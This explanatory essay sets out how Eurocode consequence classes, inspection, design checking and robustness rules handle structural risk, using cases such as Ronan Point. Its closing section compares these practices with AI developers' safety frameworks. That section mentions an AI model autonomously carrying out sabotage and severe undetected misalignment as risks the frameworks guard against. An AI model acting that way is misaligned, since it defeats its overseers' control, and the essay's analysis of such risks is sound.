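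The size of that range makes sense if inspections can catch a crack in time. Suppose each inspection has a 90 percent chance (an invented figure) of finding a dangerous crack, and the owner always repairs what the inspector finds. Each additional inspection between the crack becoming visible and the member breaking then allows a higher chance of a dangerous crack developing, while the chance of a break stays at CEN's 1 in 14,000.

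| Inspections before the break | Allowed chance of a dangerous crack in 50 years | β for the crack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 14,000 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,400 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1 in 140 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 14 | 1.5 |

Three good inspections are enough to justify the lowest target in CEN's range. The calculation assumes that the inspections are independent, which is optimistic because a crack hidden behind a stiffener stays hidden at every inspection. A weld buried in concrete belongs in the top row because it cannot be inspected.

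According to the trade journal New Steel Construction, the European steel code lets designers use either the safe life method, which aims for a detail that lasts without inspection for cracks, or the damage tolerant method, which relies on inspection and repair. Vrouwenvelder lists two corresponding requirements for structures that deteriorate. The undamaged structure must meet the ordinary target, and the probability that damage exceeds some level must stay below a limit.

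### Reversibility and the size of the harm

CEN adjusts its reliability requirements for collapse to the size of the harm, but not those for serviceability. Its guidance on reliability classes covers only ultimate limit states other than fatigue. The load multiplier KFI therefore does not apply to the beam check above, and a concert hall uses the same serviceability combinations as a block of flats. The check does depend on whether the effect is reversible. A floor vibration that stops a microchip production line for a day could cost far more than a cracked wall, but the designer would normally check it under the lighter, frequent combination because the vibration passes.

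Reversibility affects more than the size of the loss. Permanent damage costs more because it lasts until someone pays to repair it, and the cost formula can account for that with a larger loss figure. But the formula does not account for the owner's chance to react. People notice that a floor bounces, and the owner can stiffen it or move the machines before the next busy day, so the first failure also serves as a warning. By the time anyone notices a cracked wall, the loss has already happened. Inspection gives owners some of the same chance to react to fatigue, even though lives may depend on the result, which is why the fatigue target can fall so far below 3.8 without making collapse more likely.

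CEN's rules can account for large losses because the designer generally agrees the serviceability criteria with the client for each project, although a national annex may define them. A chip manufacturer can ask for a much stricter vibration limit, and a warehouse owner can accept cracks that a hotel owner would not. If a building's contents are valuable or dangerous enough, the client and the authority can agree to treat their protection as an ultimate limit state, so the higher targets apply.

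When the owner pays for both the extra steel and the repairs, a code committee has little reason to overrule the owner's choice. Köhler accepts that a private decision-maker may set a reliability requirement, but if the safety of personnel or the environment is at stake, someone has to show that the decision does not go against society's preferences. An owner can therefore decide alone how much leakage to tolerate from a rainwater tank, but not from a sewage tank, where a leak could harm people or the environment.

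## How do checking and inspection change with the class?

A higher consequence class brings more checking as well as larger design loads, because most structural failures start with a mistake that no load factor prevents. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, describes the 2003 collapse of five balconies on a new block of flats in Maastricht, which killed two people. The project team had moved a supporting column for appearance and thinned the lowest slab to save money, which left the column standing on a small concrete ridge that could not carry it. When cracks appeared during construction, the team added a steel support but did not investigate further. A criminal court fined the engineer responsible for the design 22,500 euros for failing to check the ridge properly or follow up the cracks.

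### Mistakes in design and construction

Terwel and colleagues compared three Dutch collections of failures and near misses, 741 cases in all. The table gives the share of each type of error among the cases with a known cause.

| Type of error | Building newspaper (401 cases) | Confidential reports (189) | Arbitration awards (151) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 16% | 65% | 34% |
| Construction | 43% | 35% | 33% |
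| Design and construction together | 16% | – | 23% |
| Use | 8% | – | 3% |
| Other, including faulty material and exceptional loads | 17% | – | 7% |

Overall, about 90 percent of failures are attributed to human error. The split between design and construction depends heavily on who reports the failures. Building control officers and structural engineers, who often see drawings before construction, sent in more than 80 percent of the confidential reports. Newspapers mostly hear about a structure after something has gone wrong on site or in use.

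The total is also high outside the Netherlands. Love et al. (2011) cite a 1976 survey by Matousek and Schneider of 800 failures from insurers' files for a share of 80 to 90 percent. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, report 60 to 90 percent across many studies. They explain that the figure is so high because investigators in construction usually stop once they have found an error, without asking what led a competent person to make it, such as a rushed schedule or a small budget for checking.

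Most of the victims were also not the building users on whom the consequence classes are based. Of the 43 deaths in the newspaper cases, 38 happened during construction or rebuilding. Terwel and colleagues estimate that structural failure kills about 1 in 130,000 Dutch building workers each year, but only about 1 in 90 million residents. A building's class is therefore a poor guide to the danger faced by the people who build it.

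### What extra steel does about a mistake

Ren and colleagues quote an earlier judgement that safety factors are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". Köhler's bar, which has a β of 3.8 over 50 years, shows how far this is true. Suppose a mistake leaves one bar in 1,000 with half its intended strength (both figures are invented). A faulty bar would then have a 19 percent chance of failing within 50 years, and using 10 percent more steel would lower that to 11 percent.

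| Failures per 100,000 bars in 50 years | Sound bars | Faulty bars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| 10 percent more steel | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| A check that catches three-quarters of the mistakes | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The extra steel prevents most failures of sound bars but fewer than half the failures of faulty ones. The check helps only with faulty bars, so the two work much better together than either does alone. No load factor can prevent a failure caused by a mistake that leaves no strength at all, such as a forgotten connection.

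### The three levels in EN 1990:2002

According to CEN, checking and inspection are meant to eliminate failures due to gross errors and ensure that the structure has the strength the designer assumed. Annex B, as published by BSI, has three design supervision levels (DSL) and three inspection levels (IL), one of each for every reliability class.

| Class | Who checks the design | Who inspects the construction |
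|---|---|---|
| RC1 (DSL1, IL1) | The person who prepared it | The people doing the work |
| RC2 (DSL2, IL2) | Someone else, following the firm's procedure | The organisation, following its own procedures |
| RC3 (DSL3, IL3) | A different organisation | A third party |

These are recommendations, and a country may tie the levels to the class or choose them another way. CEN also suggests grading designers and checkers by competence and experience. Another option is to control the load, for instance by limiting how much a warehouse may store.

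The load multiplier KFI is based on a comparison of designs with the same levels of supervision and inspection, so it does not account for the benefit of checking. If the designer of a concert hall uses a KFI of 1.1 and an outside firm also checks the drawings, the hall is safer than its β indicates.

CEN gives credit for inspection in one clause, which lets a designer use a lower partial factor on strength if the inspection is stricter than the class requires. Suppose a member's strength is lognormal with a coefficient of variation of 15 percent, and closer control of dimensions and materials reduces this to 10 percent. Under the Eurocode method, which sets the design strength from 0.8β, the factor needed for a β of 3.8 falls from 1.23 to 1.15. The member gets lighter but its computed reliability stays the same, so CEN calls the reduction a compensating measure and does not count it as a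 way of moving between classes. Danish Standards does not apply this clause, though Danish rules for steel allow a 5 percent lower strength factor for some products under extended checking.

### Why the 2023 annex is still optional

According to Formichi, the second-generation Annex B has separate levels for design quality, design checking, construction quality and construction inspection. A country can therefore set separate requirements for an experienced designer and an outside checker.

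Jean-Armand Calgaro, then chairman of the Eurocode committee, wrote in *Safety philosophy of Eurocodes* (2011) that the annex would "probably become normative", or binding, in the revision. It is still informative in BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), which includes the latest amendment. CEN explains that how a country applies the annex depends on its legal system, so the text is guidance for the writers of national annexes.

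Those systems differ. After the Maastricht collapse, a Dutch court punished the engineer. Irish law makes a named "assigned certifier" responsible for inspecting and certifying building work, while Denmark prescribes who must check what before and during construction. A binding European rule on outside checkers would have to fit all these systems.

*Scope of FprEN 1990*, published by the Italian standards body UNI, includes the assumption that "adequate control and supervision" will take place in design offices, in factories and on site. The load and strength factors depend on this assumption, but the European text leaves each country to ensure that it holds.

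### Compulsory checking in Denmark

Denmark's building regulations use four structural classes, KK1 to KK4. KK1 to KK3 correspond roughly to CC1 to CC3, and KK4 roughly to the most serious cases within CC3, which include grandstands, hospitals of more than five storeys and residential buildings of more than fifteen storeys. Danish Standards sets the minimum checks for each class in its national annex.

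| Class | Design | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| KK1 | Self-checking | Self-checking |
| KK2 | Self-checking and an independent check | Self-checking and an independent check |
| KK3 | Self-checking and an independent check | Self-checking and an independent check |
| KK4 | The same, plus a third-party check | The same, plus a third-party check of the records |

An independent checker must have had no part in the work but may belong to the same firm. A third party must have no financial or organisational link, direct or indirect, to anyone who did the work. This is stricter than CEN's 2002 wording, which requires only a different organisation and so would allow a sister company. Checkers must be identified in the project documents, follow a plan drawn up in advance, and record their results.

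In other respects the Danish rules require less than CEN recommends. Under CEN's scheme, an outside organisation checks every RC3 design, but a six-storey block of flats in Denmark, which is in CC3 because of its height, normally needs only an independent check, possibly by a colleague. In KK2, the full independence requirement applies only to the basis of the design, meaning the assumptions about loads, materials and the structural system. Even for a grandstand, the third party's general inspection covers the records of the independent check, not the concrete and steel. For some small, low buildings, the independent inspector may check the contractor's records instead of the work itself.

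### How many errors does a check catch?

Most of the evidence on checking comes from surveys and simulations, because nobody can plant errors in real buildings to see who finds them. Ren and colleagues describe one survey that found an average error rate of 1.63 percent for small design steps, such as looking up a value in a table. If errors are independent, a design with 100 such steps has an 81 percent chance of containing at least one error, though most errors will be harmless.

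In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) studied self-checking by looking at how engineering students reassessed examination answers. They surveyed practising engineers to study detailed independent checks and quicker overview checks. They call the data limited and the results preliminary.

*Error control in member design* simulates the design of a steel rafter. Checks with an efficiency of 0.6 to 0.9, roughly the share of errors they catch, improved reliability the most, and two separate checks were often enough to nearly eliminate failures from human error. Two independent checks at 0.6 would leave 16 percent of the errors, and two at 0.9 would leave 1 percent. According to Ren and colleagues, De Haan's later simulation of a beam design found that adding normal supervision to self-checking cut the probability of failure by a factor of about 2.4. Stewart also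 simulated construction and found that site inspection was not enough to deal with construction errors, the main cause of lost safety.

The Dutch confidential reports allow a rough comparison with practice. About 61 percent of the reported mistakes arose during design, but only 27 percent of all reported mistakes were found in that phase, so at least 56 percent of the design mistakes were missed there. The real share, including unreported mistakes, is probably lower, since a firm that corrects its own drawing has little reason to report it. Even so, the figure is a reason to doubt that ordinary office checks work as well as the rafter simulation assumes.

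*Optimization of structural design checking* compares the cost of checking with the losses from failure, again for a steel rafter. The best strategy was thorough self-checking plus an overview check, with one detailed independent check added if failure would be catastrophic. This result directly supports grading checks by consequence class, but it comes from a single type of member.

The simulations also depend on the checks being independent. Suppose each check catches 75 percent of errors, but a tenth of all errors come from a misreading of the code that everyone in the office shares. Two in-house checks then leave about 12 percent of the errors, compared with 6 percent for two fully independent checks. Adding more in-house checks cannot reduce the share below 10 percent. Calgaro similarly wrote that a small design office where one person checks all the calculations "is not robust".

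Checks can also weaken when firms know each other well. In 2011 the roof of an extension to FC Twente's stadium collapsed during construction, killing two people and injuring nine. Essential connecting bars were missing, and workers had removed temporary bracing. The same group of contractors had successfully built an earlier extension, and the Dutch Safety Board found that unjustified trust had led to too little coordination and control.

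Financial pressure on checkers is harder to deal with. The Danish definition of a third party rules out links to the designers and builders, but it does not mention the owner, who may be paying all of them and may want the job finished. Calgaro complained that firms specialising in quality control were underpaid. *Learning from failure*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, lists inadequate design checks and incorrect classification of the structure among the common factors in major failures. A wrong classification is especially damaging where checks depend on the class, because the error also removes the checker who might have noticed it.

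### Denmark's lower target

Denmark went further than CEN's discount for inspection by accepting a lower target reliability, partly in return for more control. The Danish codes of 1998 set a target annual failure probability of one in a million (β = 4.8), which was the average for designs under the 1982 codes. The national annexes of 2007 and 2008 raised this to one in 100,000 (β = 4.3) for buildings, partly because Denmark had added rules on robustness and on checking designs. The target for bridges stayed at β = 4.8. Controls on construction became compulsory only in 2018, so for about ten years the new checks did not cover building sites, where a large share of errors occur.

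A drop of 0.5 in β allows a member to be about 12 percent weaker if the combined scatter V of load and strength is 0.25. If the probabilities are taken literally, better checking could not make up for this. The drop adds 9 failures a year per million structures, whereas Proske's figures put the rate of building collapse from all causes except earthquakes at only about 3.3 per million a year. Even checks that prevented all of those collapses would not offset the added failures.

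The trade looks better if computed probabilities greatly overstate the failures that ordinary variation causes. Suppose that mistakes cause 90 percent of those 3.3 collapses, and that the lower target made the other 10 percent ten times as frequent. Checks then need to prevent only about a tenth of the collapses due to mistakes. But a weaker building survives fewer mistakes. If every mistake were like the one that halved the strength of Köhler's bar, checks would have to prevent about half of the collapses due to mistakes. De Haan's simulation suggests that a check by a second person can achieve that in design, but the gain is smaller wherever firms already had colleagues check each other's work.

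The robustness rules are a weaker justification. *Robustness of structures* explains that Denmark introduced them partly because pressure for efficiency in design and construction had increased the risk of human error. Some of their benefit must therefore have offset that increase. Danish Standards also warns that verifying robustness must not be regarded as designing against gross errors.

The cost argument doesn't support the trade either, since the cheapest strength for a structure hardly depends on how often people make mistakes. Fewer errors should mean fewer collapses, but they don't justify using less steel. The better defence of the 4.3 target, with or without the new checks, is that it is close to the JCSS's cost-based value of 4.2 for ordinary buildings.

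No one seems to have published a comparison of Danish collapses before and after the change, and there would probably be too few collapses to show much. If a country puts up 10,000 buildings a year, one or two of them would collapse within a decade at Proske's rate. Doubling the risk would raise the count to about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Errors are far more common than collapses, and Danish checkers already have to record what they find. In KK4, two people check the same design, and comparing their lists can give an estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, the likely total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40. They have found 35 between them, so about five remain. The method works only if both check the same uncorrected documents and neither sees the other's list.

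## When does a higher class require a different method instead of a larger margin?

A check can only confirm that a design follows the rules, and the design of Ronan Point, a block of flats in east London, did follow them. The block had 22 storeys of prefabricated concrete panels and no frame, so the walls of each flat carried the flats above. On 16 May 1968, leaking gas exploded on the 18th floor and blew out wall panels at the south-east corner. The storeys above lost their support, and the collapse spread downward until that whole corner had fallen. According to London Museum's *Built to fail*, the blast was relatively minor, five people died, and the building was barely two months old.

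The housing minister's statement on the inquiry (Hansard, 1968) reported that the local authority had certified that the building complied with the by-laws. The tribunal found that the collapse was "inherent in its design" and not due to faulty workmanship. According to Building's *What went wrong and why*, the tribunal believed that most structural engineers working on such blocks had not considered this kind of collapse. *Guidance on the design for structural robustness* (Andre, Anghileri and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of the connections relied on friction alone, and that the demolition later exposed poor workmanship after all. Better workmanship would still not have given the upper floors a second way to carry their load.

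The tribunal recommended steel ties at the joints and a layout that lets loads take another route if one part fails. It also wanted the gas cut off in vulnerable blocks until councils had strengthened them. In 1970 the government changed the Building Regulations to require ties in every building of five or more storeys and set a blast pressure that vital members had to withstand. Inside Housing's *The LPS files* reports that about 350 large-panel buildings in England still have mains gas.

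### Three links between an accident and a collapse

A collapse is disproportionate when the damage is far greater than its cause would justify. Ronan Point's collapse was also progressive, meaning each failure caused the next. Robustness is a structure's ability to avoid disproportionate collapse.

For any one hazard, the probability of collapse is a product of three terms:

P(collapse) = P(event) × P(damage given event) × P(collapse given damage)

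A target β for a single wall already combines the first two terms for the loads in the code, such as wind and people. It leaves out the explosion and does not include the third term for any hazard.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a tall block has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious gas explosion each year. Half of such explosions destroy a load-bearing wall, and losing the wall brings down the corner of the block nine times out of ten. Ordinary loads could also destroy the wall, with an annual probability of 1.3 in a million, the value CEN accepts for its middle class.

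| Measure | What it changes | Chance of collapse per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 22,000 |
| Raise the wall's annual β from 4.7 to 5.2 | Wall failure under ordinary loads | 1 in 22,000 |
| Add ties, so that losing the wall causes collapse 1 time in 20 | Collapse given damage | 1 in 390,000 |
| Remove the gas | The event | 1 in 850,000 |

The larger margin makes failure under ordinary loads 13 times less likely, but barely changes the total probability of failure. It would also do little against the blast, because KFI adds only 10 percent to the design loads for the highest class. Engineers estimate the pressure at Ronan Point at between 14 and 83 kilonewtons per square metre, whereas the usual code load for people and furniture on an office floor is about 3.

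### From ties to a risk assessment

EN 1991-1-7 covers explosions, impacts and unidentified accidents. Annex A of the 2006 edition divides the middle consequence class in two and recommends different measures for each class, as Andre and colleagues describe.

| Class | Typical limit | Measures beyond ordinary design |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Buildings that people seldom enter | None |
| CC2a | 4 storeys | Horizontal ties, or floors anchored to the walls |
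| CC2b | 15 storeys | Horizontal and vertical ties, or a check that the building survives the loss of any one support |
| CC3 | Taller buildings and other serious cases | A systematic risk assessment |

Countries can adjust the list. In Ireland, HouseBuild's *Technical Guidance Document A, 2012 (Building Consequence Classes 2.2)* puts single-family houses of up to four storeys in the lowest class, although EN 1990 gives homes as an example of CC2. The lowest class also includes buildings that people rarely enter, but only if they stand at least 1.5 times their own height from other buildings and from places where people go. Ronan Point, with 22 storeys, would now be in CC3.

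**Horizontal ties** run through every floor and hold the columns and walls together. For a framed building, the force that an internal tie must resist is

T = 0.8 × (g + ψq) × s × L, and at least 75 kilonewtons

where g is the permanent load on the floor, ψq the reduced variable load, s the spacing of the ties and L the span. Take an office with columns six metres apart in both directions, a permanent load of 5 kilonewtons per square metre, a variable load of 3 and a ψ of 0.5. The load on one column from one floor is 6.5 × 36 = 234 kilonewtons, so the tie force is 187 kilonewtons. Two ordinary 16-millimetre reinforcing bars can carry that. CEN lets designers count steel that is already there for other purposes.

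**Vertical ties** run through each column from the foundation to the roof. Each must carry in tension the largest load that the column receives from any one storey, here 234 kilonewtons. If an accident destroys the column below, the floor can hang from the column above.

**Support removal** is the alternative for CC2b. The designer deletes one column, or one length of load-bearing wall, from the calculation and checks that the building still stands, then restores it and deletes the next. The check does not depend on what destroyed the support. In terms of the chain, the designer sets the probability of damage to 1 and works only on the last term.

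CEN recommends limiting collapse to 15 percent of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, in each of two adjacent storeys. If the office is 30 metres by 18, each floor has 540 square metres and the limit is 81 square metres. In the worst case, every bay that touches the lost column collapses.

| Lost column | Bays that fall | Area (m²) | Within 81 m²? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1 | 36 | Yes |
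| Edge | 2 | 72 | Yes |
| Interior | 4 | 144 | No |

The edge column passes the check only if the columns above it have other support, because otherwise every floor above would fall too. With columns eight metres apart, losing an edge column would affect 128 square metres, which fails the check in a building of any size.

**Key elements** are the members that fail this check. The designer of the office can either make the floors span the gap left by an interior column or design that column for an accidental load of 34 kilonewtons per square metre, applied in one direction at a time. The figure comes from Ronan Point, but CEN recommends it for any hazard. Andre and colleagues object that there is little guidance on the area over which the load acts. On a column 0.4 metres wide and 3 metres high, the total load is 41 kilonewtons. If the column also has to support a six-metre width of wall facing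 the blast, the total is 612 kilonewtons.

**The risk assessment** for CC3 puts all three terms back. The designer lists the hazards, foreseeable or not, estimates the probabilities in the chain for each, multiplies by the cost of each outcome and adds up the results:

R = Σ P(hazard) × P(damage given hazard) × P(outcome given damage) × cost of outcome

A qualitative risk analysis is often enough. Countries usually decide what risk is acceptable, and CEN's general principle is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

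### Adding methods instead of replacing them

The US Department of Defense sets its own rules against progressive collapse for military buildings in UFC 4-023-03. It began writing such rules after a bomb attack on a housing complex for American personnel in Saudi Arabia. The 2009 version grades buildings by occupancy category, the older name for risk category.

| Category | Requirement |
|---|---|
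| I | None |
| II | Ties, plus stronger corner and next-to-corner columns or walls on the first storey; or support removal |
| III | Support removal, plus stronger columns or walls around the whole first storey |
| IV | Ties, support removal and the stronger first storey together |

For its highest class, CEN replaces the standard measures with a risk assessment, while the Department of Defense requires three standard measures together. The American approach is easier to check, because an official can tell whether a designer has met all three requirements. But it covers fewer hazards, since a designer who has met them need not consider, for example, whether the building stands beside a gas pipeline.

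European and American rules also differ over a member whose loss would cause too much damage. A European designer may keep the layout and strengthen the member as a "key element", but an American designer must redesign the structure. The American rule seems better where the hazard is unknown, because a key element offers little protection against an event stronger than the one the designer assumed. Strengthening can be cheaper if only a few members are critical.

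Canada's code commentary advises designers to take measures against severe accidents with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 a year or more. Andre and colleagues consider the idea valid but doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack.

### Do the ties work?

The European tie formula has a weak mechanical basis. CEN published no derivation, but Andre and colleagues reproduce a likely one. When a column is lost, the floor sags and the ties act like the cables of a hammock. As the floor sags further, the ties pull upward more steeply and need less force to carry the load. If four ties share the load, a factor of 0.8 implies that the floor in the six-metre example has sagged by two metres. Reinforced concrete would normally break long before sagging that far.

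Andre and colleagues present a replacement by Izzuddin and Sio. For a single line of beams, leaving out a reduction for other sources of strength, it amounts to

T = η × P / (2α)

P is the load that the lost column carried from one floor. The angle α, in radians, is how far the beams can rotate before they break. The factor η, which allows for the sudden loss of the column, is 2 unless the designer can show that the floor also resists in other ways. At an α of 0.2, or about 11 degrees, the tie force in the office is 2 × 234 / 0.4 = 1,170 kilonewtons, over six times the 187 kilonewtons that CEN recommended in 2006. The American rules also use an α of 0.2 and give about 810 kilonewtons for the same strip of floor.

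In column-removal experiments on concrete beams, the measured resistance averaged 1.02 times the value the formula predicts, but the standard deviation was 0.3, so some beams were well below the prediction. The safe angle also depends on the material. Andre and colleagues recommend no more than 0.1 for flat concrete slabs, which doubles the force, and three types of timber connector reached between 0.09 and 0.16 in full-scale tests.

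The 2006 ties still have some value, because they seldom have to carry the whole load. A floor also resists load by bending, and walls between the columns can hold it up. The designer of a four-storey office should treat the ties as a minimum connection between the parts, not as proof that the floor can bridge a missing column.

Ties can even make a collapse worse by pulling down undamaged parts. When a temporary pier of the Haengju Bridge in Seoul failed in 1992, the collapse spread through ten adjacent spans, partly because continuous steel tendons linked them. The Tasman Bridge in Hobart had no tendons continuing from span to span, and when a ship knocked down two of its piers in 1975, only the three spans resting on them fell. Dividing a long bridge into separate parts may therefore be safer, and this too is a choice of method that a load factor cannot represent.

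### The new default

The European Commission asked for stronger robustness requirements when it ordered the revision of the Eurocodes. Under the resulting clause 4.4 of EN 1990:2023, which Formichi quotes, a structure "should" have enough robustness to avoid disproportionate damage from unforeseen events, where the 2002 text had "shall". According to a note, ordinary Eurocode design is assumed to give most structures enough robustness without extra measures. Designers should add such measures when the relevant authority specifies them or, if it has not, when the parties to the project agree on them. A new informative Annex E gives guidance on what to add.

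In October 2025 CEN also replaced the 2006 edition of EN 1991-1-7. The contents list in BSI's *Eurocode 1* (2025) shows that Annex A now covers the forces on ties and key members.

The new default is reasonable for a cast-in-place concrete frame, because the Eurocode for concrete has its own tie rules, which apply in every consequence class. The 2006-era Eurocodes for other materials had no equivalent. Andre and colleagues themselves say ordinary good practice provides an "unknown robustness level" against accidents the designer has not considered. Ronan Point met the rules of its time, so compliance is weak evidence of robustness in an unfamiliar form of construction. Much therefore depends on the national authorities. Britain, for example, made the 2006 annex effectively compulsory through its national annex.

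Andre and colleagues describe four approaches that can be matched to the consequence classes. The lowest adds no requirements. The two middle ones range from simple tie rules to calculations of how the structure behaves as it deforms and moves. The highest uses risk analysis, or reliability analysis where that is appropriate. Their report is background for the Eurocode committee and is not binding.

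### The three levels in ISO 2394

ISO allows three levels of decision, and Köhler sets out when engineers commonly use each.

| Level | What the design has to achieve | When engineers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-probabilistic | Satisfy fixed design equations with partial factors | Usual consequences and uncertainties |
| Reliability-based | Reach a target β | Unusual uncertainties |
| Risk-informed | Give the best expected result, counting all consequences | Exceptional uncertainties and consequences |

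Moving from CC2 to CC3 through KFI changes a number within the first level. Köhler explains that the second level is not enough for robustness either, because a reliability calculation gives the probability of a failure but not its consequences. Unless the target already accounts for the difference, the calculation treats the loss of a column that brings down one bay the same as the loss of one that brings down half the building. The third level can account for the difference directly, and it can also be used to compare adding steel with other measures, such as inspections or a gas shut-off.

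Ties and support removal are fixed rules, like those at the first level, but the committee chose them to limit how far a collapse spreads after local damage. A designer can therefore improve robustness without estimating the probability of an explosion.

Under the Eurocode, a 15-storey block can pass with ties, while a 16-storey block needs a full risk assessment, although the risk hardly differs. ISO instead uses five classes and describes them partly by expected deaths. It recommends risk assessment for the top two, and Andre and colleagues think one of these is closer to CC2b than to CC3. ISO would therefore recommend an assessment for some buildings that pass with ties under the Eurocode.

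Expected deaths are a better guide than storeys, but Köhler says the risk assessment requires great expertise. Andre and colleagues find CEN's guidance insufficient and note that the probabilities rest partly on judgement. ISO acknowledges that not all national standards accept risk-based design. Fixed rules may therefore protect a 12-storey office better than a poor risk assessment.

The standard table does not cover cases with the most severe consequences. ISO says its principles need specific adaptation where consequences could be extreme, and gives nuclear power plants and offshore oil and gas facilities in highly sensitive environments as examples. CEN puts the most severe cases in CC4, outside the range of its ordinary rules, and the JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis above its highest class. Adding a column with a very high β to the table would not necessarily make collapse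 comparably unlikely. In the gas explosion example, even an annual β of 6 for the wall, a failure probability of one in a billion, would leave the chance of collapse at 1 in 22,000.

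## How are AI thresholds graded by severity of harm today?

AI developers also take more precautions where more harm is possible, but they usually start from what a system can do. Most of their rules are in safety frameworks, where a company sets capability thresholds and explains what it will do when a model reaches one. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies whose frameworks have rules on accountability and eight with conditions for halting development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

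### What the tiers mean

Of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, only OpenAI includes deaths and economic damage in its definition of harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the collapse of a full concert hall would probably not meet this definition.

Both of OpenAI's tiers concern harm of this size, so these figures do not separate them. OpenAI's summary says that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

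For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction. OpenAI announced in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Although it had not established that Astra was Critical, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to all uses in which the model acts as an agent.

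Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to grading by harm alone. Its critical capability levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. In April 2026 DeepMind added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The framework gives no figure for "severe" or "significant". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both levels describe a model that helps attackers with low to medium resources, and they differ mainly in how much harm could follow.

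At a tracked level, Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, it also writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and recommends how strongly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. It grades this protection on a scale from the research organisation RAND, where higher levels protect against more capable thieves. It recommends level 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI development, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams.

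Protection therefore doesn't depend only on the size of the harm. Google DeepMind thinks a stolen model that helps with weapons could be highly damaging, because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. It still recommends only level 2+, because the people who would gain most from such a model probably couldn't steal it from a better-protected system.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds for different dangers:

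- helping people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- having enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe
- automating research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons

Anthropic mostly describes the harm in words, such as "catastrophic". A footnote describes the new weapons' consequences as at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The exact numbers concern ability instead. Models reach the research threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such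 years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic lists its own plans for each threshold beside what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security at about RAND's level 4, but commits only to extending protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses. It says it can't follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, because if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

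The first version of the policy, in 2023, tied each capability level to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

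### Figures in law and in the EU code

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not grade harm above this level. OpenAI's figures are at least 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money. Anthropic does not use the statutory definition in its own policy but addresses it in a separate compliance document.

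Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to setting measurable risk tiers. They must define the tiers by a model's capabilities and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. Signatories also estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may do so in words, and the code sets no acceptable probability.

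The code grades severity more precisely in its rules for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines don't set how unlikely a company must make each kind of incident.

### An engineer's questions

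| Question | Structures, EN 1990:2002 | AI frameworks and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Are there numbers for severity? | No, only "low", "medium" and "high" | One level each from OpenAI and California; otherwise words |
| Does each tier have a target probability? | Yes, from 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 117,000 | No |
| Over what period? | 50 years, with separate values for one year | None given |
| Does the cost of safeguards count? | Not in the choice of class | Yes, as a matter of judgement |
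| Does independent checking grow with the tier? | Yes, as a recommendation | In part |

The closest thing to a probability is a verbal estimate. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" and that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. An engineer would want to multiply the chance of such misalignment by the chance that the safeguards would fail, as in the chain from gas explosion to collapse. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" as 1 percent and "somewhat likely" as 75 percent, and another takes them as 5 and 55 percent. The first gets a 1 in 400 chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail, and the second gets about 1 in 44.

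The words have no reference period either. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which limits how long each judgement stands, but it does not say whether a "low" risk is low per report, per year or for as long as people use the model. If "low" meant 1 in 1,000 per six-month report (an invented figure), the chance over ten years would be about 1 in 50.

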